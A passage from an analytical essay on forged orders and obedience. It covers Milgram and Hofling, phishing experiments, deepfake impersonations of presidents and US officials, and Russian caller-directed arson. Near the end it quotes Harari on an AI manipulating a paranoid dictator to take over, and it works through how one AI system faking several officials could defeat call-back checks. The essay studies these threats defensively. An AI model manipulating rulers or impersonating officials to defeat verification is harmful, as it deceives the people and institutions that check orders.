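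In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call on 18 hospital nurses, and only 2 got ready to give the overdose. Their caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 95% to 11%, even with so few people. But because three things changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

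A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that having colleagues around was what helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses resist the order. Delaloye and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Simply Psychology, had an actor playing a senior physician give a wrong drug order to 48 teams in a simulated children's emergency. Exactly half the teams followed the order, although everyone had colleagues in the room. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Knowing the drug may have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses more than having colleagues around did. The caller's familiar name probably helped them least, because it should have made the caller more believable.

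The nurses who refused may also have done so without checking who had called. A nurse who knows that a dose of Valium is dangerous can refuse it while believing that the doctor ordered it. Such a refusal is based on the content of the order, like the refusals at My Lai. Neither experiment included a false doctor who asked for a normal dose, as a careful forger would.

Hofling also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. They were mostly students, at a different hospital, with nobody waiting on the phone, so the comparison exaggerates, by an unknown amount, how wrong people are about themselves. But people also underestimated obedience in a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, in which 414 adults predicted far less obedience in a famous shock experiment than its participants had shown, and less from themselves than from other people.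 This supports Schneider's suspicion about the Germans who laughed at the mayor of Köpenick.

Fear of punishment explains little of what these nurses did, and it is not needed to explain why people obey someone in uniform. In a 1974 experiment by Bickman, people obeyed a uniformed guard more readily than a civilian, and it made no difference whether the guard was watching. Bickman concluded that they probably thought the guard had a right to give orders.

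### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the shock experiment in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the standard version, the volunteer could hear the actor scream from another room, and 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

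Milgram ran 23 versions with 780 people. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them and found an overall rate of 43.6%. The versions closest to the problem of forged orders gave very different results:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter stays in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, giving his telephone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
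| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| A fellow participant sets the shocks with the absent experimenter's authority | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| A fellow participant suggests shocks without that authority | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| The volunteer only reads out words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

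Obedience in Milgram's experiments fell sharply when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, yet nearly all the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a caller who said he was Dr Smith. The difference probably lies in the task. Milgram's volunteers heard what they believed was someone in pain, and stopping was easier with nobody standing over them. The nurses thought they were doing their jobs. Orders from a distance can be much more effective when the task seems routine than when it seems horrible.

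The two experimenters' conflicting instructions resemble the contradictory messages that reached German district headquarters on 20 July 1944. Most of the volunteers stopped, much like the commanders, most of whom held back. With only twenty people, the true obedience rate could be between about 6% and 44%, but even 44% is well below the standard result.

The versions with a fellow participant bear on what a forger has to fake. An ordinary man had considerable power over the volunteer if the experimenter seemed to have given it to him, and much less if he only offered suggestions. Part of this gap may exist because nobody in the second version told the volunteer to raise the voltage. Still, the gap fits Malet's success with a letter appointing him commander of Paris. The high figure for volunteers who only read out words is relevant to adjutants and signallers, who pass on orders that other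 people carry out.

Haslam and colleagues analysed the versions together and found that the experimenter's legitimacy, consistency and distance affected obedience, as did peer pressure to disobey. Peer pressure to obey had no reliable effect, and neither did the prestige of the setting. In a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 volunteers obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. A comparison with only forty people in each version could easily miss a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence that impressive surroundings don't matter.

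Psychologists disagree about why the volunteers obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will. Proponents of a rival theory, "engaged followership", think they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 study that used Milgram's method, disputes engaged followership, citing research in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. If Milgram was right, a forger may only need to look like the person in charge, but if the rival theory is right, the forger has to supply a cause that recipients believe in, as the Berlin conspirators did with their story of treacherous party leaders.

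In all these versions the volunteers had no reason to doubt that the experimenter was who he said he was. The American psychologist Thomas Blass (1999) reviewed 35 years of such work and argued that what we can learn from the results about other relationships depends on what kind of authority the experimenter had. Volunteers had met the scientist that day and could walk away from him, so his authority was very different from a commanding officer's.

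### Obedience in different countries

Blass compared studies based on Milgram's experiment and found an average obedience rate of 60.94% in the United States and 65.94% elsewhere. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. If living under a harsh government or in a deferential culture made people obedient in general, the experiment should give quite different results around the world.

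The national results behind these averages vary widely. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges gives Blass's obedience rates as 42% for India, about 50% for Spain and about 80% for Germany and Austria. India, Germany and Austria are all democracies, so the form of government can't explain the gap between the lowest rate and the highest. The German rate might seem to support the view that the captain of Köpenick exposed a national weakness.

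Culture does not explain the differences in obedience rates between countries well either. The usual measure is power distance, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced in 1980. It describes how far people with little power take it for granted that others have much more. India scores far higher on it than Germany or Austria, yet its obedience rate was lower. Different researchers ran these studies with different volunteers, and their procedures may account for much of the variation. Ethical rules adopted in the United States in 1973 and 1974 largely ended experiments as distressing as Milgram's, so nobody is likely to repeat the comparison with matched samples.

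### Power distance and false messages from superiors

Fraudulent emails allow a closer test of forged orders, because the employee receives an instruction at work from an impostor. A firm can send harmless imitations to its own staff and count how many fall for them.

The most relevant experiment comes from a master's thesis written in Istanbul. Taş (2025), in *Kültürel Bağlamda Otorite Temelli Sosyal Mühendislik Saldırılarının Etkinliği* (on how well authority-based deception works in different cultures), sent false emails to 900 employees of electricity companies in Turkey and Qatar, which score 66 and 93 for power distance on Hofstede's scale. In each country, one group of 150 got a standard notice about an expired Microsoft password, a second got a message from an individual in authority, and a third got one from an institution's audit address. The table shows how many people in each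 group entered data on the fake website.

| False message | Turkey | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft password notice | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Individual in authority | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| Institution | 18.7% | 29.3% |

The Qatari employees did no worse overall than the Turkish ones, although they should have if power distance made people easier to fool with false authority. For the two authority messages combined, 73 of 300 employees in Turkey and 72 of 300 in Qatar entered data. The share who reported the message to the company, the nearest thing in the experiment to checking, was also similar, at 14% in Turkey and 15% in Qatar.

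The countries differed in which authority people believed. Taş suggests that Turks trust institutions less and therefore rely more on individuals, while Qataris trust institutions more. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure trust. It also included only one company in each country, so it can't separate national culture from office culture. The effects were small. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was about 0.13 in each country, and the country, the kind of authority and their combination explained roughly 2.5% of the variation in who entered data. The companies kept their top executives out of the experiment and would not say which employees had had security training.

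Another field experiment does support the idea that deference makes people easier to deceive. *Spear phishing in organisations explained* reports on 593 employees who received emails asking for personal information. 19% gave it in response to a general message, and 29% in response to one with a personalised opening. Employees from high power distance backgrounds were more likely to give their details. The comparison is cleaner than one between countries because the employees received the same kinds of message, but people from different backgrounds may also differ in language or knowledge of fraud.

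Comparisons between countries give less consistent results. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites a study in which Indian participants were more susceptible than both Americans and Chinese. India and China have similar power distance scores, so something else must explain the difference between them. The review also describes an earlier experiment in Qatar that fooled 44% of 129 company employees, far more than any message in Taş's study. The quality of the message can evidently matter more than the recipient's nationality. Experience may matter too, since another study in the review found that users were 59% less likely to click on spam in countries where spam was more common.

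Claims of authority help deceivers in many places. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* analysed simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees and found that signs of authority made people more likely to click. However, the study used only nine different emails, which may have differed in ways other than their use of authority. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), a survey of 164 people, authority and urgency both made respondents more susceptible, while education made no significant difference. The survey can't show that Pakistani culture was the reason because it didn't compare Pakistan with another country.

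All of this work is about culture, which is a poor proxy for regime type because a democracy can have deferential offices and a dictator can rule people who privately despise their superiors. Power distance scores also describe what a population accepts, but a lieutenant deciding whether to check an order with headquarters has to consider what his own general will do to him.

### From suspicion to a call-back

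Power distance may have a clearer effect on whether people speak to their superiors at all. *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with 1,063 people in total. In the first, people who were more accepting of unequal power communicated less effectively with superiors, but no less effectively with colleagues or subordinates. The researchers suggest that fear of authority explains this. If they are right, a deferential officer who doubts an order may be willing to ask a colleague about it but not a general. A call-back procedure might then work better if it had him call a duty officer of his own rank instead of a superior.

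Deference can also make people follow security rules. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) reviews an argument by Vance and colleagues that sanctions deter employees from breaking security policy more effectively where power distance is high, partly because people there accept sanctions as normal. If so, an order to verify every unusual instruction would be especially effective in a deferential service. That favours the suspicion claim, provided the general accepts having his or her own orders verified.

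People often fail to act on their suspicions, even in offices where the penalty for checking is slight. In January 2026 the Australian bank CommBank questioned and tested 1,126 employees, managers and business owners about workplace scams, many of which involve payment requests that seem to come from a senior leader or supplier. *Smarter than your boss?* (2026) reports that 76% of employees had spotted a scam in time to prevent it, compared with 53% of managers. Where a scam succeeded, 42% of employees and 20% of managers had felt suspicious at the time.

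If the obedience claim is right, managers should do better than employees, because they have less reason to fear the boss. If they do not, it may be because they receive more convincing scams or are busier. After a scam had succeeded, however, employees were about twice as likely as managers to report having had doubts that made no difference, which fits the idea that questioning a senior person is harder for junior staff. These reports relied on memory, and people may have exaggerated their foresight. CommBank also found high workplace stress in 59% of organisations where scams succeeded and 38% where they failed.

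### Military training and the sense of responsibility

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied how orders affect people's sense of responsibility for their actions. In her experiments, volunteers press a key that may give another person a real, painful shock, either by choice or on orders. Each press also sounds a tone after a short delay, and the volunteer estimates the delay. People tend to judge it shorter when they feel they caused the result, so the estimate is an indirect measure of that feeling, which psychologists call the sense of agency.

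Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, first compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians' sense of agency was 0.6 standard deviations lower under orders than when they chose freely, a medium-sized effect. The cadets' sense of agency was about the same in both situations, because it was already low when they chose freely. It made no difference whether a military officer or a civilian gave the orders.

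A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they were free to choose, while privates with long experience as subordinates did not show this difference. Dropout among cadets with little sense of agency does not seem to explain the result, because those who stayed had a lower sense of agency than those who left. Caspar and colleagues therefore suggest that officer training may restore a sense of agency that being at the bottom of a hierarchy reduces. They did not follow the same people over time, so this remains a guess. If it is right, it would help explain why Doucet and Mizutani acted while the men under them stood in ranks, though both also knew more than those men did.

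Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found that the sense of agency fell both in people who received commands and in those who gave them, so it doesn't seem to pass from one to the other. A chain of command could therefore contain nobody who feels that checking is his job. The officers who met Willi Herold similarly each relied on someone else having looked at his papers. Disobeying doesn't necessarily restore the sense of agency. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when disobeying helped someone.

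None of these volunteers was given a doubtful order to verify, and a person can feel fully responsible for an action without checking who really ordered it. They also had nothing to fear from refusing. Caspar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot ethically use coercion in the strict sense, meaning force or the threat of it. The nurses risked angering a doctor, and the office workers risked an awkward conversation. Researchers cannot test how many of them would have phoned to check an order if misjudging it meant prison.

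## Faked voices, broadcasts and calls since 2022

Criminals and intelligence services aren't bound by the ethical limits on experiments. Since 2022, callers posing as Russian security officers have threatened people with treason charges and talked some of them into setting fire to government buildings. Other forgers have imitated two presidents and several senior American officials, with much less effect. Most of these forgers addressed civilians or politicians rather than soldiers, so the cases show more about how people respond to a state's authority than about how an army handles its orders.

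### Two presidents on the air

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into a news programme on the television channel Ukraine 24. *Russian War Report* (2022), by DFRLab, which tracks disinformation, describes how they changed the news ticker to show messages that seemed to come from President Volodymyr Zelensky. The messages told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that he had fled Kyiv. A synthetic video of Zelensky saying similar things circulated the same day.

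Zelensky filmed a short reply that called the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the fake's poor picture and sound, and DFRLab mentions nobody who laid down arms because of it. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". Forgers can improve the picture, but they will find it much harder to stop a president from replying while he still has a camera and a connection. Some commenters in Russia still speculated that Zelensky had posted the fake video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

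The fake Vladimir Putin address was more plausible. On 5 June 2023, radio stations in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, near the Ukrainian border, broadcast a voice like his. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'*, the voice said Ukrainian forces had invaded three Russian regions, martial law now applied there, and Putin would sign a decree on full mobilisation that day. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) judged the voice probably artificial. The broadcast also told people to evacuate, which wouldn't have seemed absurd because shells and drones had been hitting the area for days.

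The Kremlin's spokesman denied the address hours later and blamed hackers. Officials in Belgorod and Voronezh also called it false. It is hard to know whether anyone left because of it, since people near the border had already been leaving to escape shelling, as DW reported. RFE/RL reports no mass evacuation.

Nothing here suggests that Russians were more willing than Ukrainians to obey a false president. But the comparison is weak, because a listener in Belgorod lost little by waiting for news, while a Ukrainian soldier who obeyed would have become a prisoner. Broadcasting also has a drawback that a private call avoids, because it soon alerts the person being imitated.

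### American officials by text and telephone

In May 2025, American senators, governors and business executives reported messages from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that some recipients at first thought the texts were official requests. The impersonator asked one legislator for a list of people Trump might pardon.

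Several legislators became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Trump that the real Wiles could have answered herself. The impostor also asked for cash, and the messages had broken grammar, were more formal than her usual style and did not come from her number. Better software can correct grammar but can't supply private knowledge the forger lacks. General Juste's question about Armada in 1981 worked in a similar way.

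The next target was Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that someone opened a Signal account in his name in mid-June 2025 and contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July. An official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

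None of these people was Rubio's subordinate, and a foreign minister who ignores an American colleague's voicemail breaks no rule. The messages were more like requests than orders, so their failure is only weak evidence that officials in a democracy would refuse a forged order.

These cases do show how slowly an open society can notice impersonation carried out in private. The FBI first warned the public in May 2025, dating the campaign from that April. By December, it had traced such activity back to 2023 in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). In that notice, the FBI lists flaws to look for, such as distorted hands, but acknowledges that AI-generated content is now often hard to identify. Its more useful advice is to find a number for the official independently and call it.

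### Arson for a false FSB

In August 2022 a 65-year-old Muscovite, Yelena Belova, set fire to a military official's car and shouted pro-Ukrainian slogans, although her relatives said she supported the war. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) recounts that callers had persuaded her to take out loans and send them the money, then told her that burning the car would help Russian soldiers. They had also convinced her that the policemen who arrested her were bandits. The Berlin conspirators of 1944 took the same precaution by calling the party leaders, who could have contradicted them, traitors.

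The best count of such attacks comes from the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) compares them with arson by people protesting against the war:

| Year | Attacks directed by callers | Anti-war attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

The callers' targets included enlistment offices, banks, police stations and post offices. Sixty-five of the 92 attacks in 2024 took place between 13 and 27 December. Mediazona also counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, in many of which people poured green dye into ballot boxes. The callers often claimed to be from the police or the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

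Later attacks were deadlier. Small Wars Journal's *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (2026) describes a car bomb that killed three people near a Moscow police station on Christmas Eve 2025. One of them was the young man in the car, who had apparently followed a caller's orders. According to the article, Ukrainian agents very likely ran or assisted the campaign, though no single attack can be confidently attributed to them. Ukraine's authorities publicly distance themselves from the campaign.

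Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, Russian journalists who write about the security services, attribute the obedience to fear. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, they describe a 16-year-old girl who was carrying a bomb in her rucksack when police stopped her near the city hall in Volgodonsk. People posing as FSB officers had threatened her with prison for treason, then offered her a way out if she delivered what she thought was money to a corrupt official, and she never rang the police. Soldatov and Borogan argue that decades of terror have left people feeling so powerless that they would rather follow foolish instructions than question them.

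The threats are believable. Small Wars Journal cites a Russian-American sentenced to twelve years in prison for giving $51.80 to a Ukrainian charity. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, found his caller's story unconvincing and refused to burn an enlistment office until the supposed FSB officer threatened his family.

Other victims seem to have been eager rather than afraid. Mediazona found no clear opponent of the war among the convicted, and court papers often described them as patriots who supported the president. Callers told Zhumagul Kurbanova, aged 66, that attacking an enlistment office in St Petersburg was her duty as a citizen and would help catch criminals. They promised her 50,000 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million. She went home afterwards expecting thanks, but a court sentenced her to ten years. In a September 2024 survey cited by Small Wars Journal,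 63% of Russians said that the security services deserved trust. Trust in the FSB, as well as fear of it, may lead people to do what an FSB officer asks.

Much of the rest is ordinary fraud. The callers usually took a victim's savings first, then promised to return them in exchange for the attack. They sought out elderly and isolated people and stayed in frequent contact. One 82-year-old pensioner in Perm spoke to them 155 times in nine days. According to Mediazona, most people who lose money to such callers then break off contact. Soldatov and Borogan themselves cite an estimate that phone scammers approached half of all Russians in 2025. Nobody knows how many of those callers asked for arson, but if fear of the FSB were enough by itself to make people obey, there would probably have been more than a few hundred attacks.

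Two cases in Meduza's *You gave your word that you’d help the FSB!* (2024) also fit the fear explanation badly. Natalia Odintsova, a Moscow professor, had helped collect signatures for an anti-war politician and found it quite plausible that the FSB was investigating her, but she hung up once the caller mentioned large sums. Murad Ibragimov, 65, checked with his bank, which told him that the document the callers had sent was false and that his savings were still there. When he tried to withdraw from the "secret operation", a "colonel" came on the line, berated him and threatened to send a convoy for him. He paid two million roubles, then two million more after a real policeman told him that the callers were swindlers.

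When Ibragimov checked, both the bank and the police told him the truth. In the first section's model, a recipient who learns the truth acts on it, but Ibragimov was still getting calls from people who could respond to each thing he learned by invoking another authority. A sailor named Eduard Ovcharenko also had doubts, but lost them when his callers sent him a photograph of an official-looking assignment.

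Fear probably helps callers most by keeping victims from asking anyone else. Callers made victims promise silence, sometimes in a signed "non-disclosure agreement", and threatened to prosecute them if they told anyone. An order to keep a secret from one's family would sound odd coming from a bank, but not from a security service. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss that she was working with the FSB and must not discuss it. He said at once that swindlers had deceived her, but she did not believe him.

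Russian courts give people who realise afterwards that they were deceived another reason not to report it. In 23 of the 45 verdicts that Mediazona studied, judges held that the deceived person had colluded with the callers. The longest sentence was thirteen years, for a woman who had live-streamed the attack believing she was helping the FSB. As with Malet's officers, such severe punishment could not deter people who suspected nothing.

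Ukraine, which has an elected government but is at war, faces the same trick. Its security service, the SSU (2026), says that Russian operatives pose as its officers, send summonses with forged signatures, and threaten to prosecute people for things like buying medicine from Russian websites. It reports dozens of attempts uncovered in 2026, but not how many people obeyed. War and harsh treason laws may therefore help these callers as much as autocracy does. According to Small Wars Journal, Americans would probably be harder to recruit this way because they trust their government less and their courts are milder, though it doesn't rule it out. The American restaurant managers who strip-searched employees on a fake policeman's orders are a reason to be cautious about this prediction.

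### Iran's commanders in the bunker

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran and killed much of the leadership of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, including its commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh. The American news organisation ProPublica reports that Israel had sent Iran's top military leaders a false message calling them to a meeting in an underground bunker, which its aircraft then destroyed. Twenty people died. The report is based on interviews with ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, who had an interest in making their services look clever.

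Earlier accounts are less definite. Israel's army said it had identified the meeting, and an unnamed Israeli quoted in Ynet's *'We knew they would meet'* said Israel had known how to keep the commanders there. Drawing mainly on interviews with senior Iranian officials, Fassihi reports in the New York Times article *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes’ extensive toll, officials say* that Hajizadeh and his staff ignored an instruction not to gather in one place. Her sources mention no false summons, but they spoke within a day of the attack and might not have known of one.

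If ProPublica's sources are right, this is the clearest recent case of a forged order inside an autocratic service. Its recipients were generals, and few people could have punished them for calling to check it. The order contradicted a standing instruction, which should have prompted such a call. But the commanders also had an obvious reason to meet, since the country was under attack or about to be. None of the published accounts says whether anyone tried to verify the message. ProPublica attributes the success to Israel's ability to penetrate enemy communications, so calling back over the same network might have been useless.

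### False news for NATO planners

In late 2025 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection software, took part in a NATO experiment on how AI-made content affects military decisions. The published account of the results is the company's own post, *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, its head of public-sector business. Experienced planners received accurate reports on a fictional region and a fabricated news video. According to the passages quoted in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action based on the video.

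The company, which sells automated deepfake detection, concludes that armies urgently need it. The quoted passages don't include the number of planners or what a similar group decided without the video. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the video affected the decision.

Even a careful version of this experiment would show the danger of manipulated commanders rather than forged orders, because the planners gave the orders themselves.

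### A single suspicious ruler

In an interview with Spotmedia, Yuval Noah Harari says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations. But to take over an authoritarian system, he says, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". He adds that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from popular revolts, and that a ruler who gives AI too much power could become its puppet.

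Harari's argument is persuasive about policy. A president who wants to cancel an election needs the cooperation of many people who may legally refuse, and a dictator needs fewer. But the word "paranoid" complicates the argument. It is easy to turn a suspicious ruler against a loyal general but hard to convince him of an inconvenient truth, as Stalin showed when he dismissed the warnings in June 1941. It might therefore be easier for an AI to make such a ruler purge his army than trust a new adviser. Rival agencies that report to him separately would also make him harder to manipulate, unless they all used the same system to write their reports.

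The argument only partly applies to forged orders. A forger who imitates the president has to deceive only one clerk or duty officer, not Congress. Separate institutions protect that person only if the order has to pass through them or if he checks with one of them in time. The Florida prison released two murderers even though the United States has all the institutions on Harari's list. During the Spanish coup attempt, while the cabinet was held hostage, Spain's democracy depended for a night on one man's telephone calls.

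Harari's point does apply to how much a successful forger can gain. A forger would gain less by imitating an American president than by imitating a dictator, because courts and states can stop much of what a president orders, though they could not quickly recall a military strike.

### When the forger answers the call-back

Both kinds of state use personal recognition as a check, and AI makes it less reliable. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quotes an American military official describing false identities "convincing enough to fool the people who know the real person best". Major Remer changed sides in Berlin because he knew Hitler's voice. An officer in his position today would have much less reason to believe what he heard, even if the voice was real.

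It also removes a limit on the number of attacks. The arson callers needed teams of fluent Russian speakers and days of conversation for each victim. According to a forecast in Small Wars Journal, AI will let far fewer people run such operations, in more languages and with better-chosen targets. Even if the share of people who obey stayed tiny, the number of attacks could grow substantially.

The worst effect would come from a system that could imitate several officials at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer calls three people to check an order, and each faked official has a 30% chance of convincing him. If each fake succeeds or fails independently, all three will convince him only 2.7% of the time. If one system produces all three, and is either good enough for all of them or for none, the figure is 30%, because the calls he takes as three separate confirmations amount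 to only one.

This assumes that the forger can intercept the calls or get the officer to ring the wrong numbers, which takes more than a good fake voice. If he can, he creates a captured centre without seizing a building or recruiting a conspirator. Democracies then lose some of their advantage, because a judge or minister is no harder to imitate on the phone than a party secretary. Their officials also tend to speak in public more, which gives a forger more to copy. But in an autocracy, a subordinate may be allowed to ask only one or two people, so a forger has fewer voices to fake.

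Conspirators could benefit from deepfakes without faking anything themselves. In 1944 the radio reported that Hitler was alive, and most district commanders held back. Plotters today could tell their officers that any such broadcast was a deepfake, much as some Russians explained away Zelensky's denial. Byman and colleagues see this as a particular problem for democracies, which depend on information that people can trust, according to Brookings's summary of their paper. An autocrat may have the same trouble convincing his subjects that he is alive if they already disbelieve the state broadcaster.

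Officers can check orders without relying on a face or a voice on a call by agreeing on codes in advance, meeting in person, or requiring a countersignature from someone in the same room. But a conspirator who holds the codes can still misuse them. Physical limits, such as the Saudi air force's restrictions on fuel, are harder to get round.
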